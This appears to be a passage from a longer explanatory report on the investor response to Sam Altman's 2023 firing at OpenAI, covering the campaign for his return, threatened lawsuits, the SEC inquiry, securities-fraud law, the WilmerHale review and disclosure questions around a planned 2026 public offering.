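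### The campaign for Altman's return

Other venture investors made fewer public statements but did more privately. Thrive Capital, Joshua Kushner's New York firm, was OpenAI's largest investor after Microsoft. It had invested nearly $130 million in early 2023, at a $29 billion valuation. In October it agreed to lead a tender offer for employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation, according to *The rise of Joshua Kushner* (Shontell, 2023).

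By Sunday 19 November, Microsoft, Thrive and Tiger Global were working together to bring Altman back and replace the board, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Irish Times (2023). They were considering possible new directors, including Taylor, who later became chairman. Sequoia Capital talked to Altman separately and encouraged Microsoft's executives to help bring him back, The Information reported. Some other funds hedged, promising to support Altman wherever he went.

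Forbes described the plan in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Investors Plot Last-Minute Push With Microsoft To Reinstate Sam Altman*. Senior researchers would revolt, Microsoft would withhold computing credits, and investors might sue, until OpenAI's new management accepted that its position was untenable. The revolt did happen, and the venture firms could encourage it through the tender offer, which was probably their strongest source of leverage. Thrive had not yet wired the money, and it told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect what it did next. Employees who had expected to become rich within weeks now had a financial reason to want him back, as well as any loyalty they felt.

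The venture investors' interests diverged from Microsoft's on Sunday night, when Nadella announced that he was hiring Altman. Microsoft would have Altman's team to work with whether they joined Microsoft or returned to OpenAI. Beltran (2023), in *OpenAI’s investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back*, pointed out that the venture firms would be left with shares in an emptied OpenAI and no new Altman company to invest in. From then on, they needed Altman to return to OpenAI.

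### Reinstatement or reasons

The Financial Times reported that no outside investor received a clear reason for the firing, and that their shock turned to dismay and then to anger. One venture capitalist speculated to Fortune that somebody might have orchestrated the whole affair to get rid of OpenAI's unusual structure.

Khosla, Thrive, Tiger Global and Sequoia reportedly asked for Altman's return, not the directors' reasons for firing him. Nadella, by contrast, says he pressed the board for specifics. Lightcap told Shontell that he called Kushner within an hour of hearing the news and expected him to demand "a full run-down", but Kushner asked how he was and what he could do to help. The story comes from a grateful friend in a flattering profile, and Lightcap did not know the board's reasons anyway, but it is consistent with what the venture investors reportedly asked for.

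The investors decided that they wanted Altman back before they could have known what he was supposed to have done. One participant told the Financial Times that the campaign had been in the works since the minute he lost his job. Lightcap's memo ruling out malfeasance did not come until Saturday. Investors who believed it could reasonably think that no remaining reason was worth destroying the company for, but the memo could not have been why they started the campaign.

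Minutes after the announcement, one investor, whom the Financial Times did not name, defended the board's right to act, saying that this was how OpenAI was meant to operate, even if the consequences might be devastating. The investor was commenting on the board's powers, not on Altman, and knew no more than anyone else at that point. No named investor appears to have said the same.

Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* named Khosla among the "potentates of Silicon Valley" and blamed "a conspiracy of extremely rich people" for defanging a nonprofit over a personnel decision. The investors did coordinate, but the article leaves out the 700 employees, who had more power over the board than the venture firms did. It also wrongly says that OpenAI had to oust its entire board, although D'Angelo kept his seat.

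### The lawsuit that investors threatened

On Monday 20 November, some investors were working with legal advisers on a possible suit against the board because they feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars. Tong, Hu and Godoy interviewed law professors for *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* and reported that the investors' chances were poor. Minor Myers of the University of Connecticut said that OpenAI's structure left nobody quite "in the seat of an injured investor".

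The directors owed their legal duties, such as taking care and not enriching themselves, to the nonprofit, and these duties leave a board a lot of room to decide who runs the organization. Paul Weitzel of the University of Nebraska added that OpenAI's operating arm was a limited liability company, a form that can narrow directors' duties further and insulate them from investors. He thought the investors would have a "weak case" even if they found a way to sue, because the law gives companies wide latitude to make business decisions that backfire. "You can fire visionary founders," he said, and Apple had done so with Steve Jobs. The investors had also signed papers stating that the mission came before their returns.

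Venture firms were still exploring legal action that Monday, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023). One of them believed several firms would contribute to it. It was unclear what the firms would allege, and they do not appear to have filed a suit. Altman got his job back the following night, and The Information reported that the $86 billion share sale was soon back on track, so the investors no longer had a loss to sue over.

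## The SEC inquiry and whether investors should have been told the reasons

The venture investors' threat to sue faded once Altman was back. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws against misleading investors, then examined whether anyone had misled OpenAI's investors. In December 2023 it sent the company a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. The Wall Street Journal first reported the inquiry on 28 February 2024.

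### What the SEC asked for

SEC officials in New York were conducting a civil investigation, according to OODA Loop, a technology and security site that reposted much of the Journal's article. They sought internal records from current and former OpenAI officials and directors, asked some senior officials to preserve documents, and were examining Altman's internal communications.

Some of the Journal's sources called the inquiry a predictable response to the board's statement about candor. One said the SEC had not pointed to any specific statement by Altman that it considered misleading, as BusinessLIVE's *US SEC probes whether OpenAI investors were misled* (2024) also reports. The sources were anonymous, and anyone close to OpenAI had a reason to make the inquiry sound routine, but "predictable" seems right. If directors announce that a chief executive has not been candid with them and won't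 say about what, a securities regulator will naturally wonder whether he was candid with investors. A fuller statement from the board might have answered that question.

Neither the SEC nor OpenAI appears to have announced an outcome. The SEC often closes investigations without accusing anyone, so the lack of news is not evidence for or against Altman.

### What counts as misleading an investor

The main federal rule is Rule 10b-5, which covers private companies as well as listed ones. Its text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* (1948), forbids schemes to defraud and, in the part that matters most here, misleading statements. To win a case under that part, the SEC has to show four things:

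1. Someone made a false statement, or a true one that misled because it left out something important.
2. The false or missing fact was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important.
3. The speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. Texas Lawbook, a legal news site, calls this a "scienter-based" claim, after the Latin for "knowingly".
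4. The statement had a connection with somebody buying or selling securities.

Private investors who sue must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The SEC doesn't have to show either, and it can bring some cases about the sale of securities under another statute that requires it to prove only carelessness.

Suppose Altman did tell the directors that a safety committee had approved three GPT-4 enhancements when it had approved one. That might be a good reason to fire him, but the directors were not buying shares, so it would be securities fraud only if the claim, or something based on it, reached people who were trading OpenAI's shares. This may be why the SEC wanted Altman's internal messages, which could show what he knew when he or the company was telling investors something else.

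Saying nothing is usually not fraud either. The US Supreme Court unanimously decided the leading case, *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), six weeks after the Journal's report. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulfur content of about 3 percent. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5 percent from 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. When Macquarie announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its stock fell 41 percent, and an investor, Moab Partners, sued.

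The Court held that the part of Rule 10b-5 about misleading statements prohibits half-truths but not "pure omissions", where a company says nothing on a subject. This is so even if another rule required the company to speak, although the SEC can still punish a breach of that rule. OpenAI was a private company in 2023 and did not have to file the regular public reports that such rules mostly govern.

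### An invented buyer in the tender offer

OpenAI's employees sold shares in a tender offer that closed in February 2024 and valued the company at more than $80 billion. Imagine a fund that spends $50 million in such a sale. (The fund and its paperwork are fictional.)

In the first version, the sale document describes OpenAI's products and revenue but doesn't mention the firing. The fund knows from the newspapers that the old board distrusted Altman, but not why. Two years later it reads the testimony in Musk v. Altman and feels cheated. It probably has no claim, because the document left out the firing entirely.

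Now suppose the document states that "the nonprofit board receives timely information about every product release", and its writer knows that directors learned of ChatGPT from social media. The statement could be a half-truth, but the fund would also have to show that the missing fact was material. It might argue that, had it known, it would have estimated a 10 percent chance of another break between Altman and a board, which would halve the value of its shares. Most investors would want to know about an expected loss of 5 percent, or $2.5 million. But if the writer honestly believed the statement, the fund could not prove fraud against them, even though the statement was wrong.

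At least one real statement, Lightcap's memo, was similar. It gave an overly sweeping assurance about the reasons for the firing to employees who were about to sell shares in the tender offer. But nothing public suggests that he knew the assurance was wrong, so a fraud claim over the memo would probably fail.

OpenAI's officials were pitching the tender offer to investors while the SEC was investigating and before the Journal made the investigation public. It is not publicly known whether they told the buyers about the subpoena.

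### The WilmerHale summary

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review the firing. The lawyers went through more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. On 8 March 2024, nine days after the Journal's report, OpenAI published a summary of the review, about a page long.

WilmerHale found that a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the directors led to the firing. It found that the directors acted on an "abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond to their concerns. It also found that they acted within their broad discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Bret Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters that the review had also concluded the old board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins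 OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

This is close to what Nadella said about competence, in politer language. The summary is much less clear than it looks about whether the firing was justified. "Did not mandate removal" means only that the directors could properly have kept Altman, which leaves open whether they could also properly have fired him. WilmerHale also concluded that the directors' public statement "accurately recounted" their decision and rationales. So they did fire Altman because they thought he had not been candid, but the summary does not state whether they were right about that.

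WilmerHale's most important finding for investors is that the board did not fire Altman over concerns about OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. WilmerHale also ruled out concerns about product safety, security and the pace of development. The first finding is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only the directors' motives. They could have fired Altman without looking at what OpenAI told its investors, so the finding doesn't establish that those statements were accurate, which was the SEC's question.

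An outsider cannot check any of this, because the summary describes no incident, includes no reply from Altman, and mentions "additional issues" that WilmerHale identified on its own without saying what they were. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the lawyers heard Murati's account of the skipped safety review, or how they reconciled it with their finding on safety. The directors who decided what to publish held their seats because of the settlement that brought Altman back. They had good reason to want the matter closed, and *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) described them as "attempting to close the door" on it.

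A full written report may not exist. OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had submitted one, but OpenAI's announcement mentions only findings and briefings.

The missing details that could matter most to shareholders concern Altman's own investments. In a letter to Altman of 8 May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited reporting by the Journal that the old board had been troubled by how little it knew about those investments. The letter adds that the new board set up an audit committee to review conflicts of interest, but that OpenAI disclosed no details. It also cites a report that Altman proposed OpenAI put roughly $500 million into Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had invested $375 million. The deal would have raised Helion's value more than sixfold, to about $35 billion.

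The committee relied on press reports, and its letter requests documents rather than making findings. But an investor has a much more direct interest in a chief executive's side deals than in who knew about the launch of ChatGPT. If the directors did fire Altman partly over undisclosed investments, WilmerHale's assurance about "OpenAI's finances" was narrower than it sounds, because it did not cover Altman's own finances.

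### Why the directors stayed silent after the vote

The directors no longer needed secrecy once Altman knew he was fired. But according to Keach Hagey's reporting, they still felt unable to reveal that Murati had given them some of their most detailed evidence, because they were counting on her, as interim chief executive, to calm the staff.

Toner's complaint that Murati would not tell her staff about her part in the firing is consistent with this. In a deposition quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Toner said Murati had waited "to see which way the wind would blow" without realizing "that she was the wind".

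Without a full explanation from the board, employees heard other accounts of the firing. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", Piedmont Exedra reported. The directors could not easily answer that claim without saying what Altman had done.

Protecting a source was a good reason for the board to withhold what she had told them, but they had other material. Toner and McCauley had learned about ChatGPT from social media and could have said so without exposing anyone. This example might not have persuaded the staff, but it would have given Nadella something specific when he asked, and made it harder for him to attribute the firing to jealousy or for Khosla to blame effective altruism.

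### The wider case for and against telling investors

Murati made the practical argument for disclosure at the time, when she pressed the directors to justify the firing more fully so that the company would hold together. Nadella's complaint supports a second argument, that investors can't judge a board without knowing its reasons. The third argument, as with the fund above, is about price. Someone buying shares should be able to estimate the risk that a chief executive will fall out with his directors again. Ten state attorneys general argued along these lines in 2026.

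Buyers in the tender offer do not seem to have demanded much of a discount. They paid a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, compared with the $86 billion valuation Thrive had agreed to before the firing. This is weak evidence that they considered the reasons for the firing unimportant, because by then Altman was back and most of the directors who distrusted him had left.

The need to protect witnesses is a reason against disclosure, and it applies to the many employees who cooperated with the WilmerHale review as well as to Murati. OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline along with the summary. Staff would be less likely to use the hotline if the company had just published their colleagues' complaints.

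Legal risk is another likely reason OpenAI didn't publish a detailed report, though its summary doesn't give a reason. The SEC was investigating and Musk had just filed his first lawsuit, so a detailed report would have given opponents a list of incidents to use. By publishing it, OpenAI could also have lost the legal privilege that lets a client keep its lawyers' work confidential. These are good reasons for a company to keep quiet, but they protect OpenAI rather than the people buying its shares.

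The last argument is that if the nonprofit was meant to resist investors' pressure, as McCauley believed, its directors owed investors no special explanation. That is probably correct, but it is a poor argument for telling nobody. The nonprofit's stated purpose is to benefit humanity. If its directors thought the head of a leading AI company could not be trusted to tell them the truth, the public had at least as strong an interest as investors in knowing why.

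Most of these objections apply to a full report. OpenAI could have published a short account of the main incidents, with Altman's replies and without witnesses' names.

Microsoft and the venture firms do not seem to have pushed to learn the reasons. None of them is known to have asked publicly for the WilmerHale findings, though they may have learned more in private, Microsoft perhaps through its board observer. After the firing, investors reportedly objected to the nonprofit's control of the company, and in 2024 OpenAI began planning a restructuring to reassure them, according to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*. Investors who expected the board to lose its power would have had less reason to care why it had fired Altman.

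### What a listed company would have had to disclose

If OpenAI had been a listed company in 2023, it would have had to report Altman's firing to the SEC on Form 8-K within four business days. Under Item 5.02 of that form, which covers departing executives and directors, a company that fires its chief executive must report the firing and its date, but not the reason. The OpenAI board's one sentence about candor disclosed more than the form requires.

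Altman was also a director, and the form requires more disclosure about some directors' departures. A company must briefly describe the circumstances if it removes a director for cause, or if a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates. The director can reply by letter, which the company must also file. If OpenAI had been a listed company, it might therefore have had to explain why Altman lost his board seat, though probably in a few careful lines.

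### The planned share sale

OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public made the question more pressing. On 12 May 2026, the day after Nadella testified, the attorneys general of Montana and nine other states asked the SEC to vet OpenAI's filings closely. Columbia Gorge News reported that they wanted OpenAI to disclose the "specific circumstances" of the 2023 removal, including the board's findings on Altman's candor and his failure to disclose outside investments, and what OpenAI had done about them since. They also asked for a full account of his personal investments in companies that do business with OpenAI.

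The letter assumes that the old board made specific findings. The board may not have made any formal ones, since WilmerHale found that it acted without a full inquiry.

The attorneys general had a good argument that the venture firms lacked. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reports their warning that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI. Pension funds invest through pooled funds, and when a pooled fund includes a company's shares, the pension fund owns them whether or not anyone there trusts the company's chief executive. A venture firm in the tender offer could ask questions and decline to buy if it disliked the answers.

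The law is also stricter about omissions in a public offering. A company must file a registration statement describing itself and its risks, and investors can sue if it leaves out a material fact that the rules require, even if the omission doesn't make any statement in it misleading. It is debatable whether any rule requires a company to explain a firing from three years earlier, which may be why the attorneys general asked the SEC to insist on an explanation.

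Grinstein (2026) reported in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* that OpenAI filed in June for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. A confidential filing lets the SEC review a draft before the public sees it, so outsiders can't tell whether the draft discusses the events of 2023.

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, also wrote to the SEC to ask that OpenAI be made to disclose its governance risks in full. Two of its members, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), explained why in July in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*. They wrote that a special class of stock gives the nonprofit almost complete control over who sits on the company's board. The nonprofit would keep that control even if it sold its entire 26 percent stake. They also objected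 to the SEC's proposal to require less disclosure in the largest offerings. Aguilar and Bracy campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring and were not writing about the 2023 firing, but they describe much the same risk, since directors with a duty to a mission could again make a decision that costs shareholders a great deal.

In September Altman told Fortune that OpenAI's IPO would not happen in 2026. Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that Altman said "everything happening with safety" made this "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that the IPO could come in 2027 or later.
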